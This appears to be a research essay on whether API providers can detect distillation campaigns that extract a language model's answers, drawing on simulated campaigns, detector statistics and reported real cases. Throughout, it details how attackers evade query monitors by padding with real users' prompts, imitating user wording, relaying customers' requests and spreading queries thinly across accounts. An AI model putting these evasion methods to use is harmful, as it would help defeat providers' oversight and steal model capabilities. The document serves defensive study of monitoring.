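How much this matters depends on how common legitimate groups are. If ten operate for every campaign, only one in eleven of the groups that a perfect timing search finds will be a campaign. Khilar found one group of accounts used in rotation in each of the three Chutes hours. At that rate, a service with 100,000 active accounts would have roughly 30 to 60 such groups at any time. A provider that checks customers' identities would probably have fewer, and would already know which accounts belong to the same organisation. Khilar recommends using timing only after a content alarm or alongside human review, and never using it to ban accounts automatically.

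If a provider's terms forbid resale, it can close a relay's accounts for that reason alone, without knowing why the accounts are connected. Closing them may well stop an extraction campaign, but it doesn't establish that there was one. A relay that saves its customers' answers to train a student model can send exactly the same requests, at the same times and through the same accounts, as one that deletes them.

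## What it costs an attacker to ask only what users ask

An undetectable campaign does a provider little harm if the student model learns little from it. The limits on detection concern only what a monitor can detect, not how useful the answers are for training. If users' questions make poor training material, an attacker has to choose between hiding and learning, so a monitor is useful even though attackers can evade it. But an attacker loses nothing by hiding if users' questions teach the student as well as any others.

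To test this in the October 2026 study of query monitoring, Khilar trained a student model on each simulated campaign and compared what the student learned with how often the detectors caught the campaign.

### What the student learned from each campaign

The student was SmolLM2-360M, an openly available model with 360 million parameters that solved 3.5% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems before training. Khilar assembled the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected. The dataset questions and their solutions came from MetaMathQA, a public collection of machine-generated mathematics problems. The users' questions came from WildChat, along with ChatGPT's original replies. Khilar trained the student on each set for one pass and then tested it on 400 GSM8K problems. The figures are averages over two training runs with different random seeds.

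| Campaign of 3,000 queries | Weeks in which the most robust detector caught this type | Gain on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset problems | 100% | 10.4 points |
| Half dataset problems, half users' prompts | 50–57% | 7.6 points |
| Dataset problems rewritten to match users' prompts | Evaded every detector | 4.4 points |
| Least detectable campaign | 4% at most | 2.2 points |

In the second campaign, the users' prompts are padding. They produced no measurable improvement in the student's test results, so a padded campaign gained about as much as an unpadded one half its size. The attacker can make up the loss by sending more queries. Other detectors force the attacker to use more accounts instead. Khilar notes that attackers who adapt to one of these, SEAT, need 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

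The least detectable campaign took all its prompts from real users, but half of those prompts were mathematical. An ideal monitor would expose an account with that mix after about three queries. Khilar's detectors missed the campaign because they had to find the colluding accounts among real and varied users. An attacker who matched users' exact mix of topics would need about 101,000 queries to collect the campaign's 1,500 mathematical questions.

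Khilar also let the attacker write questions instead of collecting them. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters rewrote 5,000 dataset problems in the style of real users' messages without changing the answers. A classifier could still tell the rewrites from real prompts almost perfectly, and only 395 passed as real. Khilar therefore weighted the sampling of all the rewrites to match real mathematical prompts as closely as the classifier could measure. This campaign evaded every detector and kept 42% of the dataset campaign's gain, the most of any undetected campaign. But it reused the few convincing rewrites so heavily that it was equivalent to only about 151 different questions.

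In another version, each colluding account copied a real mathematics user's week of queries but replaced the mathematical questions with rewrites. The student gained 3.5 points from 1,891 queries. Every detector that examines queries missed the campaign, but a monitor that tracked the share of accounts devoted mainly to mathematics detected it 58% of the time.

An attacker who cared only about the student's score would have done better to ignore the detectors. At 1,640 queries a week, the dataset campaign typically set off its first alarm in the first week. By then, Khilar estimates, the student would have gained 8.8 points, twice the gain from the best undetected campaign. Under the stricter rule that limits false alarms over the monitor's whole life, the alarm came in the third week, after a gain of 12.7 points. A provider that reviews its traffic weekly can cut a long campaign short, but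 it may act too late to protect a skill that takes only a few thousand questions to copy.

### How far to trust the figures

The student began with 14 correct answers out of 400, and the least detectable campaign added about nine, a gain of 2.2 points. At such low scores, the difference between two results on 400 problems has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so chance could account for much of that gain. The gap between gains of 10.4 and 4.4 points is nearly three times its standard error, which makes it much harder to attribute to chance.

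The comparison also favours MetaMathQA because it contains thousands of problems of the same type as GSM8K's, while WildChat's users asked about whatever mathematics they needed. The smaller gain from hiding among users' prompts may therefore be partly due to training on a different kind of mathematics. Khilar tested this by keeping only the users' prompts that most resembled GSM8K problems. Only 972 qualified, and a campaign built around them gained 1.1 points, so there is no sign that a closer match in subject helped. The answers also differed, and the experiment didn't test whether that mattered. An attacker with a live teacher could ask for a full worked solution to every user's question instead of accepting the reply that the user got.

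The attacker also had a limited supply of prompts. Its pool came from a fifth of WildChat's users and held only 2,933 mathematical prompts. When Khilar extended the least detectable campaign to 10,000 queries, it had to repeat prompts and add ones on other subjects, and the gain was only 1.5 points. The model that wrote the imitations was also very small. Today's leading models would probably imitate users much better, so a better-equipped attacker could exceed the 42% figure.

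### Skills that the student already has

Hiding the attack did not weaken it when the student model already had the skill. Khilar repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a slightly larger model that could solve about a third of GSM8K before any training. From 900 queries, it gained 8.6 points when all were dataset problems, 10.1 when half were users' prompts, and 11.2 when all were dataset problems that looked natural. The differences are small enough to be chance, and the model was only learning the answer format.

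Khilar distinguishes this elicitation from the transfer of a skill that the student lacks. The number of useful questions helps tell the two apart. SmolLM2-360M was still improving at 10,000 questions, as expected if it was learning the mathematics. On the harder MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 12.0 points from 1,000 questions and 11.6 from 4,000, which looks like elicitation again. Padding half of each campaign reduced those gains by 0.6 and 2.0 points.

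An attacker who can imitate users without any penalty is less alarming when the student already has the skill and needs only 100 examples to show it, because the attacker could take those examples from a public dataset and never query the provider's model. A provider loses most when the teacher has a skill that the student lacks, and in that case imitating users made extraction much harder. However, students lack fewer skills as open models improve. The next generation may need only a little prompting to show a skill that the current one has to learn from thousands of answers.

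### How few examples a student needs

Other recent work has trained useful students on far fewer examples, particularly agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. In *Learning to Act with Task Progress* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters completed 72.4% of unfamiliar tasks after training on 404 demonstrations from a larger model, and 76.9% after training on 808. The larger model completed 88.1%. *D-Skill* (2026) reports scores of 72 to 73% on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, after training on 99 teacher episodes, including failed ones. *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) found that improvement in a small model that answers questions about videos levelled off at about 700 examples.

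The number of examples can understate the number of queries. An agent typically sends a request for each action, so if a demonstration takes 20 actions, 404 demonstrations require about 8,000 requests. Selecting good examples can require even more. In *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 1,000 mathematics examples that addressed their weaker skills, chosen from 100,000 answers the teacher had already written. An attacker would have to collect all 100,000 before choosing. Scores were only 1.4 to 1.6 points higher than with random selection, so an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed could skip this step and lose little performance.

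These results may also owe a good deal to elicitation, since the students had already learned a lot before they saw any of the teacher's answers. Even so, they show how small a campaign for one skill might be, and campaigns that small are nearly impossible to detect by volume. At the typical 33 queries per account per week, 3,000 questions would take about 91 accounts one week, or eight accounts twelve weeks. A single account could send the 8,000 requests for the agent in about 17 days at 20 requests an hour, which is light use for customers who connect their own programs.

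The limit of fourteen accounts posing as mathematics users also looks less strict, because those accounts would collect about 2,800 mathematical answers, nearly twice as many as the least detectable campaign contained. However, SmolLM2-360M learned very little from the mathematics users ask about.

A company that wants to improve a leading general model needs far more. Anthropic reported three campaigns in February 2026. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the smallest, with 150,000 exchanges, as barely a serious experiment. The other two collected about 16 million exchanges between them. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per exchange, that is 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to make a real difference. The corresponding stage of training for Olmo 3, an open model, used about 20 billion.

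Attackers face obstacles besides the number of exchanges they need. Interconnects points out that a teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse, and that reinforcement learning, now central to building the best models, requires the student to generate its own attempts. Anthropic takes the threat more seriously, reporting that distillation produced significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. The smallest campaign in that report involved about 400,000 exchanges, so an attacker might still need hundreds of thousands.

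An attacker can therefore keep a narrow campaign small, but has to ask about its subject more often than users do, so the wording of the queries is the better clue. In a broad campaign, the attacker can match users' mix of subjects but needs so many queries that they are much harder to spread thinly, so volume and account records are the better clues.

### What a stock of good questions is worth

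Both kinds of campaign need suitable questions, and collecting them adds a cost. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that research on extraction has largely overlooked this cost. In their view, an attacker who already has data like the victim's gets little from the victim except labels, which may be cheaper elsewhere.

The experiments tested classifiers for two tasks, CIFAR-10 (sorting small photographs into ten categories) and MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The attacker had a random part of the victim's training data, without the labels, and sent only those examples as queries.

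| Attacker's share of the training data | Student's accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Student's accuracy, MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| 50% | 92.1% | 81.9% |
| Victim's accuracy | 95.5% | 83.6% |

Student models trained on the data's true labels, which required no queries, did about as well as those trained on the victim's answers. The victim's answers did not make the students learn faster, even when they included the full list of probabilities. The data the attacker already had mattered more than how it chose the rest of its queries. Adding unrelated images helped attackers who held 1% of the CIFAR-10 data a great deal, but it improved results by at most 1.4% for those who held half.

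Shafran and colleagues also worked out when extraction is cheaper than paying for labels. Amazon's labelling service would charge about $2,400 for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. An attacker with no suitable images can send the target model 20 million artificial ones, but this saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker with 3,000 suitable images breaks even at $0.80 per query.

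They conclude that the threat is often exaggerated, because the attacker's costs are comparable to the victim's. That follows for an attacker without data, but the break-even price of 80 cents for an attacker with good data supports the opposite conclusion, since real services have charged much less. Krishna and colleagues estimated that copying a film-review model would cost less than a tenth of a cent per query. An attacker with good data may gain only labels, but can get them very cheaply.

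The argument is weaker still for chatbots, which Shafran and colleagues did not test. A person can label a photograph in a few seconds, but the answer to a programming question may be a working program with an explanation. Someone who holds 1,000 good programming questions still needs the answers, which take more work to produce. Shafran and colleagues make a similar exception for medical data, where labels are costly. Their finding about the attacker's own data does seem to apply to chatbots, because a shortage of useful questions that looked like users' own also held back Khilar's undetected campaigns.

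### When customers supply the questions

A relay has no such shortage. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) explains that a relay decrypts each customer's request before forwarding it over a second connection, so it can read everything that passes through. It can also save the answers without sending a single extra query, and its customers pay for the service. Relays are now a common way to reach language models, according to Miao and Huang (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*

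The supply of real user queries can be large. Anthropic reported that one relay forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days. If its customers asked about mathematics as often as WildChat's users did, the relay received about 4,400 mathematical questions in that time, about 1.5 times as many as Khilar's attacker had in total.

Relays are the strongest reason to doubt that imitating users must be expensive. They don't help with every subject, because Khilar's student model learned little from users' mathematics questions, and collecting those questions through a relay would not change that. But an attacker building a general assistant or a programming agent wants answers to the requests its own customers will send, and a relay receives such requests all day.

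A relay's traffic may still differ from that of ordinary accounts if it mixes customers' questions in one account. Suppose two successive questions from one user concern the same subject 60% of the time, and a relay shares each account among ten customers at random. Successive questions in the account then come from the same customer only 10% of the time. They will share a subject about 6% of the time, not counting cases where different customers happen to ask about the same subject, so the account will change subject unusually often.

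Conversations could leave a clearer trace. A program that talks to a model usually resends the earlier messages with each new one, so a relay that changes accounts mid-conversation shows the provider the same messages under two names. A relay can avoid this by keeping each conversation in one account. This may also save it money, since some providers store recently processed text and charge less when the same account sends it again. *KeyPooling* (2026) examines relays from outside by testing whether one customer's request can reach text stored for another, which can happen when a relay sends both customers' requests under a single identity.

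Selective forwarding could also be detectable. A relay might send only the most valuable requests to the expensive model and the rest to a cheaper one. Miao and Huang developed a test that can estimate what share of requests a relay diverts to another model. Choosing requests by value changes the mix of subjects the expensive model receives, while diverting them at random does not. But users differ so much that some choices would hardly stand out. For example, Anthropic says that one company forwarded only requests from selected users of programming tools, and accounts that send only programming requests are common on a service that programmers use.

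Timing can sometimes reveal a relay. Khilar's November 2026 study simulated relays with realistic timing but did not examine their prompts. A relay that used its accounts in a fixed order left a clear pattern, even though its customers' requests arrived independently. One that sent requests in bursts stood out because all its accounts were busy or idle together. A relay that received requests steadily and picked accounts at random looked like a set of unrelated customers. The software flagged this last relay on an overloaded server, but only because slow answers made unrelated requests overlap. The effect disappeared when Khilar considered only when requests began.

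No one has tested whether the wording of a relay's traffic would reveal it. Khilar lists a relay simulation, with and without mixed sessions and selective forwarding, among the experiments that would most change the study's conclusions. No experiment is needed for a relay that gives every customer a separate account, forwards everything, and attracts the same range of customers as the provider does. Each of its accounts contains exactly what a real user asked, so a query-only monitor could flag them no more often than it flags legitimate accounts. If the relay's customers instead came mostly from one country or profession, the provider might notice an excess of accounts of that type.

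## Whether a monitor still works across a whole population of users

Without a relay, an attacker struggles to collect enough useful questions that are indistinguishable from real users' questions, so most campaigns will differ measurably from ordinary traffic. The argument that many harmless-looking queries form a pattern relies on this difference. But a provider has to find it among legitimate users who also differ from the average, often in groups, such as students with the same homework deadline or a company running scripts. These groups may hide a difference that exists in theory or is obvious in a test on tidy datasets.

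### The most distinctive legitimate group

Suppose a monitor scores groups of accounts by how unusual their queries are together, and raises an alarm when the week's highest score passes a threshold. Some group always has the highest score, even in a week without a campaign. Let M be the highest score of any legitimate group in a week. In the October 2026 study of query monitoring, Khilar defines the benign-coordination barrier as

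B = the smallest τ for which Pr(M ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 1%, the most distinctive legitimate group scores above B in at most one week in a hundred. A monitor with its threshold at B detects only campaigns that score above B.

Khilar demonstrated the effect by simulating queries to an image classifier. With 100 accounts, 20 of them colluding, the detectors caught every campaign. Khilar then added legitimate clusters of ten accounts that sent half their queries to one narrow region. These clusters scored 83 to 159 on a measure of how concentrated a group's queries were, compared with 26 to 30 for the campaigns. One tight cluster per window was enough to reduce detection to zero. Detectors that instead counted images the classifier was unsure about still worked with one such cluster but failed with more.

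The number of legitimate groups may matter too. If an average of ν groups appear each week and their scores are independent, the provider must set the threshold so that a single group exceeds it with probability

−ln(1 − α)/ν ≈ α/ν.

For α = 1%, a campaign has to outscore 99% of legitimate groups if one such group appears each week, and 99.99% if 100 appear. Real chat traffic did not follow this model for the score that Khilar used most, whose threshold stayed between about 3 and 4.4 as the population grew from 250 to 10,000 accounts. A larger population therefore does not necessarily raise the threshold.

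### How the monitor compares accounts

Khilar's monitor examines one week of queries at a time. It first computes a topic fingerprint for each account from the embeddings of its queries. The fingerprint is a list of several hundred numbers, each corresponding to one direction in the embedding space. Queries on the same subject add up in the fingerprint, while queries on scattered subjects largely cancel out.

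The monitor then compares each fingerprint with the four preceding weeks of traffic. Let ρ be an account's fingerprint, *n* its number of queries, μ the average contribution of one past query, and Σ the covariance of those contributions, which records how they usually vary. The account's deviation from normal traffic is

y = Σ^(−1/2) · (ρ − nμ)/√n.

Subtracting *n*μ removes what *n* ordinary queries would have produced, so asking about a popular subject is not treated as suspicious. Chance variation grows with √*n*, so dividing by √*n* makes accounts with different numbers of queries comparable. The factor Σ^(−1/2) gives less weight to directions in which users normally vary a lot.

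The next step is to search for accounts that deviate in the same direction. The first version of the monitor found the strongest pattern that accounts shared and selected the accounts contributing most to it. Padding a campaign with ordinary prompts defeated this method. In a simplified example, ten colluding accounts each deviate by 6 units towards mathematics, and one student deviates by 10 units towards chemistry. The strength of a pattern is the sum of the squared deviations, which is 10 × 6² = 360 for the campaign and 10² = 100 for the student. If half of each colluding account's queries are ordinary, its deviation falls to 3 units and the campaign's strength falls to 10 × 3² = 90, so the monitor selects the student instead.

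Khilar's remedy, called hollowed selection, rescales every deviation to the same length and ignores each account's similarity to itself. It also removes any change that all accounts share that week. In the example, each colluding account now matches nine others, so the campaign has a strength of 9. The student matches nobody and has a strength of 0. Padding doesn't change either number, but with real accounts it still helps the attacker somewhat, because chance variation obscures the direction of a small deviation.

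Finally, the monitor scores the selected group by comparing how concentrated its queries are at two scales:

T = ln(concentration on a broad subject) − ln(concentration on near-duplicates).

Khilar expected legitimate groups to repeat themselves more than extraction campaigns do. If a campaign's queries are 30 times as concentrated as normal on a broad subject and 1.2 times as concentrated on near-duplicates, its score is ln(30/1.2), or about 3.2. A company whose queries all follow one template might have concentrations of 30 and 20 times normal, for a score of about 0.4.

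Khilar calls the original version the two-scale test. Hollowed selection uses the same score but chooses the group differently. A third version, multi-outlier selection, scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score, in case a legitimate group has the strongest pattern.

### Setting the threshold

Calibration, or setting the threshold to produce the intended rate of false alarms, was the first thing to fail on real traffic. Khilar developed the monitor on 56 weeks of WildChat conversations, treating each network address as an account, and used the last 24 weeks for testing. Thresholds set on early weeks to produce 1% false alarms produced 12% in later weeks. The later weeks contained more extreme individual users, and people's topics had changed.

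If a provider creates more clean data by recombining accounts from different weeks or shuffling queries among accounts, it breaks up the legitimate groups that the monitor has to tolerate. If 20 students ask about one assignment, shuffling scatters their questions over hundreds of accounts. No group stands out in the shuffled data, so the provider sets the threshold too low. In the image simulation, when accounts were resampled independently, one detector raised false alarms in 31% of clean windows and another in all of them. Resampling whole windows lowered the rate to 0.6%.

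Khilar therefore set thresholds using whole past weeks, comparing each with the four weeks before it. Of the detectors first tested this way on full weekly populations, only the two-scale test met the 1% false-alarm target, with a rate of 0.7%. The others had rates of 2.9% to 14.2%.

One of the other detectors, MMD, measures how far a batch of queries is from past traffic. It caught a campaign of MetaMathQA problems in 60% of the development weeks, with 11.6% false alarms. The two-scale test caught the same campaign in 93% of those weeks. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, MMD had caught every window of pure attack traffic, with 0.3% false alarms.

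The clean traffic probably explains much of the difference, since it came from fixed datasets in their experiments but changes from month to month on a real service. When Khilar chose the threshold with hindsight to give exactly 1% false alarms, MMD still caught 58% of the campaigns. MMD could therefore distinguish many campaigns from clean traffic, but the right threshold was hard to predict from past weeks.

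The reference and the threshold both come from past traffic, so slow change in that traffic can corrupt the calibration. Such change greatly weakened every detector Khilar built.

### The test on 17 unseen weeks

Khilar made many design choices after seeing results from the same 24 test weeks, so those results are probably too favourable. To get a fairer estimate, Khilar froze the monitor, recorded 13 predictions, and then ran the monitor once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. Khilar used the 31 weeks before them only as history for the references and thresholds.

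Each simulated campaign used 50 accounts that sent about as many queries as typical users. Khilar tested each detector on windows, which are samples of accounts from one week. A detection counted only if the alarm went off with the campaign present and not without it. The table shows how often each type of traffic set off the three detectors in windows of 64 to 252 accounts.

| Traffic | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
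|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Dataset campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Dataset campaign, half padding | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Least detectable campaign | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Random prompts from real users | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate benchmark run, 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Legitimate benchmark run, 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

The detectors still caught 86 to 100% of dataset campaigns when Khilar switched to a second encoder or used whole weekly populations of 260 to 469 accounts. In the main test, hollowed selection caught 50 to 57% of padded campaigns, depending on the random draw. It caught 89% with the second encoder and 96% with whole weekly populations. The second encoder was closely related to the first, so its results are not independent confirmation.

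Multi-outlier selection caught 36 to 42% of padded campaigns in the development weeks but none here. It takes the highest score among up to 20 groups, which raises the scores of clean weeks and therefore the threshold.

Legitimate users were also more coordinated in the later weeks. Khilar measured coordination by dividing the strength of the strongest shared pattern by its strength after shuffling queries among accounts, so a ratio of 1 means no more coordination than chance. The ratio rose from 1.14 in the development weeks to 2.22 in the later ones. A monitor that works in one period may therefore do worse in another, even on the same service.

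Hollowed selection gave the least detectable campaign a higher score than a clean window in 97% of comparisons, but raised an alarm only 4% of the time. The alarm threshold has to exceed the scores of nearly all clean windows, so a campaign can score well above a typical one without setting off an alarm. If high scores recur week after week, a test that accumulates evidence might catch the campaign, but Khilar has not run that test on hollowed selection. The score is also high partly because each colluding account mixes many people's prompts.

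A simpler detector, which counts the traffic each topic receives, caught the least detectable campaign 10% of the time and padded campaigns 37% of the time. Its false-alarm rate was 1.5% in the same windows but 11.3% for whole weeks.

The false-alarm rates are less certain than they look because many windows came from the same few weeks. In the development weeks, hollowed selection raised no false alarms in 960 windows, but those windows covered only 24 weeks. Even if false alarms occurred in 12% of weeks, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 24 weeks.

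### When few accounts belong to the campaign

In all these tests, the colluding accounts made up at least a tenth of the population. Fifty colluding accounts on a service with 100,000 accounts would make up only 0.05%. To study smaller shares, Khilar pooled accounts from different weeks into larger populations and hid the same 50-account campaign in each. The detection rates below use thresholds chosen with hindsight to give a 1% false alarm rate. A real provider could not set thresholds this way.

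| Accounts | Colluding share | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection | Multi-outlier selection, padded campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 3% | 100% | 17% |

The two-scale test failed in large populations because it selected the wrong accounts. When Khilar gave it the true list of colluding accounts, their score exceeded the threshold at every population size. The test had selected legitimate groups because their patterns were stronger than the campaign's. Hollowed selection failed for the same reason. Multi-outlier selection examines several patterns, so it can still find a campaign whose pattern ranks fourth or fifth in strength.

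Realistic thresholds removed much of this advantage. In populations of 5,000 to 7,552 accounts, multi-outlier selection raised false alarms at best 5% of the time, instead of 1%. It caught 53 to 100% of unpadded campaigns but only 3 to 10% of padded ones. Khilar concludes that no detector in the study was both well calibrated and effective when 2.5% or fewer accounts were colluding.

A provider with enough investigators might accept a false alarm every 20 weeks to catch unpadded campaigns, but against padded campaigns the detection rate was hardly better than the false-alarm rate. The pooled populations were also probably easier to monitor than real ones, because accounts taken from different weeks don't share deadlines or news.

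Splitting a large population into small windows does not help detect collusion. If a provider randomly divides 100,000 accounts, 50 of them colluding, into 1,000 windows of 100, most of the colluding accounts end up in different windows, leaving no group to detect. Khilar tested windows with one colluding account each, and every detector failed in all 352 tests.

The shares may be larger in practice, since real campaigns can use far more than 50 accounts. Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in February 2026, which would be 2.4% of all accounts on a service with a million. Khilar found no usable detector for shares in that range, but did not test a campaign of that size.

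### Customers who look like distillers

In the 17 unseen weeks, a legitimate ten-account run through the GSM8K questions set off each detector about as often as a dataset campaign did. This matches the result from the development weeks, and further experiments on those weeks help explain it.

Campaigns using human-written questions from GSM8K set off the two-scale test 94% of the time, compared with 79% for machine-generated problems from MetaMathQA. Repeating some questions word for word lowered detection only from 79% to 73%, so the lack of near-duplicates does not explain why campaigns were detected. Legitimate runs through MMLU, which covers many subjects, set off the alarm only 2% to 7% of the time. The monitor therefore seems to respond when several accounts concentrate on a subject that ordinary traffic rarely covers, whatever their reason.

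Better calibration would not solve this problem, because the law-matching limit applies. If benchmark runs are common, any threshold high enough to avoid flagging most of them will also miss most extraction campaigns that resemble them.

WildChat records consumer conversations, while benchmark runs are more common among API customers. The false-alarm rates of about 2% may therefore underestimate those on a commercial API. A provider could exclude customers it knows are testing its model, but this requires account records, which a query-only monitor cannot access.

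### How many flagged accounts are really colluding

Judging accounts one at a time makes false alarms a larger problem, because nearly all accounts are legitimate. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) compares a simulated distillation session with one from a heavy legitimate user and finds them hard to distinguish on more than half of the listed features. It recommends analysing an account's sessions over many days. The simulation's designers chose how much the two sessions overlap, so the comparison illustrates the problem but does not measure how severe it is.

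Let *A* be the number of accounts, *K* the number that are colluding, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate per account. The share of flagged accounts that are really colluding is

Kd/[Kd + (A − K)f].

If 1,000 of a million accounts are colluding, a detector with a 90% detection rate flags 900 of them. Whether the detector is useful then depends on how many of the other 999,000 accounts it flags.

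| False-alarm rate per account | Legitimate accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are colluding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

Even at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, a provider that banned every flagged account would ban more legitimate customers than colluding accounts. This depends heavily on how many accounts are colluding. If there were 24,000, about 69% of flagged accounts would be colluding even at a 1% false-alarm rate.

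Repeated checks flag more innocent users. If each legitimate account has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each week, independent of other weeks, about 5% of them would be flagged at least once in a year, or roughly 50,000 customers in this example. The true number would be smaller if the same unusual users set off the alarm repeatedly.

Published false-alarm rates can be hard to interpret for this reason. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes new measures on its Claude models. Khilar's November study of timing cites it for a false-positive rate below 0.1% and mentions the rate together with account bans. But 许's October 2026 news report, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, attributes the rate to a classifier that blocks attempts to extract the reasoning Claude writes before it answers.

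A classifier of this kind judges individual requests, so its false-positive rate is a poor guide to how many accounts a provider would wrongly ban. If each legitimate request had an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, about 3% of users who sent 33 requests in a week would have at least one blocked. The classifier also checks whether a request asks for hidden reasoning, which a natural query, such as a question about algebra, need not do.

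A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate passes its flagged accounts to another test, also with 90% detection and 1% false alarms. This leaves 810 colluding accounts and about 100 legitimate ones, so 89% of those remaining are colluding. However, the calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A legitimate company that runs a benchmark from ten accounts on one credit card could fail both a test of its questions and a test of its payment records.

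Searching for groups avoids some of these difficulties because accounts rarely deviate in the same direction by chance. Legitimate groups still cause false alarms, as they do in a search based on timing. In the 17 unseen weeks, 94% of the accounts that multi-outlier selection flagged were colluding. In the larger populations with realistic thresholds, 54 to 73% were, even though only about 1% of all accounts belonged to the campaign. Khilar estimates that the method would flag about 160 legitimate accounts a week on a service with 100,000, but this extrapolates from weeks with fewer than 500.

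## What the campaigns caught so far show

Unlike an experimenter who plants campaigns in test traffic, a provider doesn't know which campaigns its detector missed. The documented cases are still useful because they involve real attackers on commercial services and far more accounts than Khilar simulated. How much we can learn from a case about natural queries depends on which signal exposed the campaign and whether its prompts matched what real users ask.

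Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government, which attribute the campaigns to named Chinese companies. These attributions rest largely on account records that outsiders cannot inspect.

### The campaigns reported in February 2026

In February, Anthropic reported that three companies had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, but Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, so we can't calculate a daily rate to compare with ordinary use.

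The accounts attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods, produced identical traffic patterns and coordinated their timing. Some of their prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, and Anthropic says this variety made the coordination harder to detect. Anthropic linked the campaign to Moonshot through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff. It linked another campaign to MiniMax through metadata and infrastructure, and checked the timing against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

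Much of this evidence concerns attribution rather than detection. A match with a public profile can show who runs a set of accounts, but an investigator must first have a reason to look at those accounts. Anthropic states that reason most directly when it says the prompts' volume, structure and focus "were distinct from normal usage patterns". So by Anthropic's account, none of the three campaigns matched normal use.

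One proxy network, a service that resells access to Claude, brought its traffic closer to real use by mixing extraction queries with unrelated customers' requests, much like the padding that weakened Khilar's detectors. It ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic still found the network, so padding does not guarantee concealment. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the wording of the queries helped, and that many accounts can leave traces in payment and network records however well the operator mixes the queries.

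### The campaigns reported in September 2026

By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven companies. The largest, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Alibaba's software added a fixed prompt to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. Once an analyst notices such a prompt, a simple text search will find every account that sends it. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

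Anthropic says that Moonshot, by contrast, forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its own model's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Relayed requests are the hardest case for a monitor that checks only queries, because real people wrote them.

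Anthropic gives enough detail to estimate how busy the accounts were in four of the campaigns.

| Campaign, as Anthropic attributes it | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu, processing extracted reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
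| Moonshot, one relay | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 5.6 |

At the peak, each Alibaba account sent about 150 times as many requests as each relay account. The relay's accounts averaged 39 requests a week, close to the 33 that typical users sent in Khilar's chat data. If requests were spread evenly, a cap of 100 a day per account would have cut Alibaba's peak from 3 million to 350,000 requests a day without affecting the relay. But staying that inconspicuous is impractical for a very large campaign, since Alibaba would have needed about 540,000 accounts to reach its peak at the relay's rate.

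The comparison is rough because one figure is a peak and the other is an average. Over the three months, Alibaba's traffic averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, or 470 per account if the number of accounts stayed at 3,500. The relay's figure may also understate how busy its accounts usually were. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot from May to July, about 250,000 a day. If the same 5,380 accounts had sent them all, each would have averaged about 46 a day.

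Two other companies also used real users' prompts. DeepSeek relayed requests from customers who used certain programming tools. Anthropic counted over 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, though not all were relayed requests. Xiaomi saved its users' sessions and later replayed them to Claude. Campaigns built on real users' prompts are therefore already happening on a large scale, and Anthropic has found at least three.

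These are the closest cases to a campaign that matches real use, but Anthropic describes its detection methods only in general terms and doesn't say which signal exposed each campaign. All three companies also sent requests other than users' questions. Moonshot and DeepSeek tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, and Xiaomi had Claude judge answers and reconstruct programming environments from saved sessions.

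All three also used proxy services, which Anthropic looks for using metadata and signs of irregular activity. Some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so investigating one company could lead to the others, but not to a company that kept its accounts separate.

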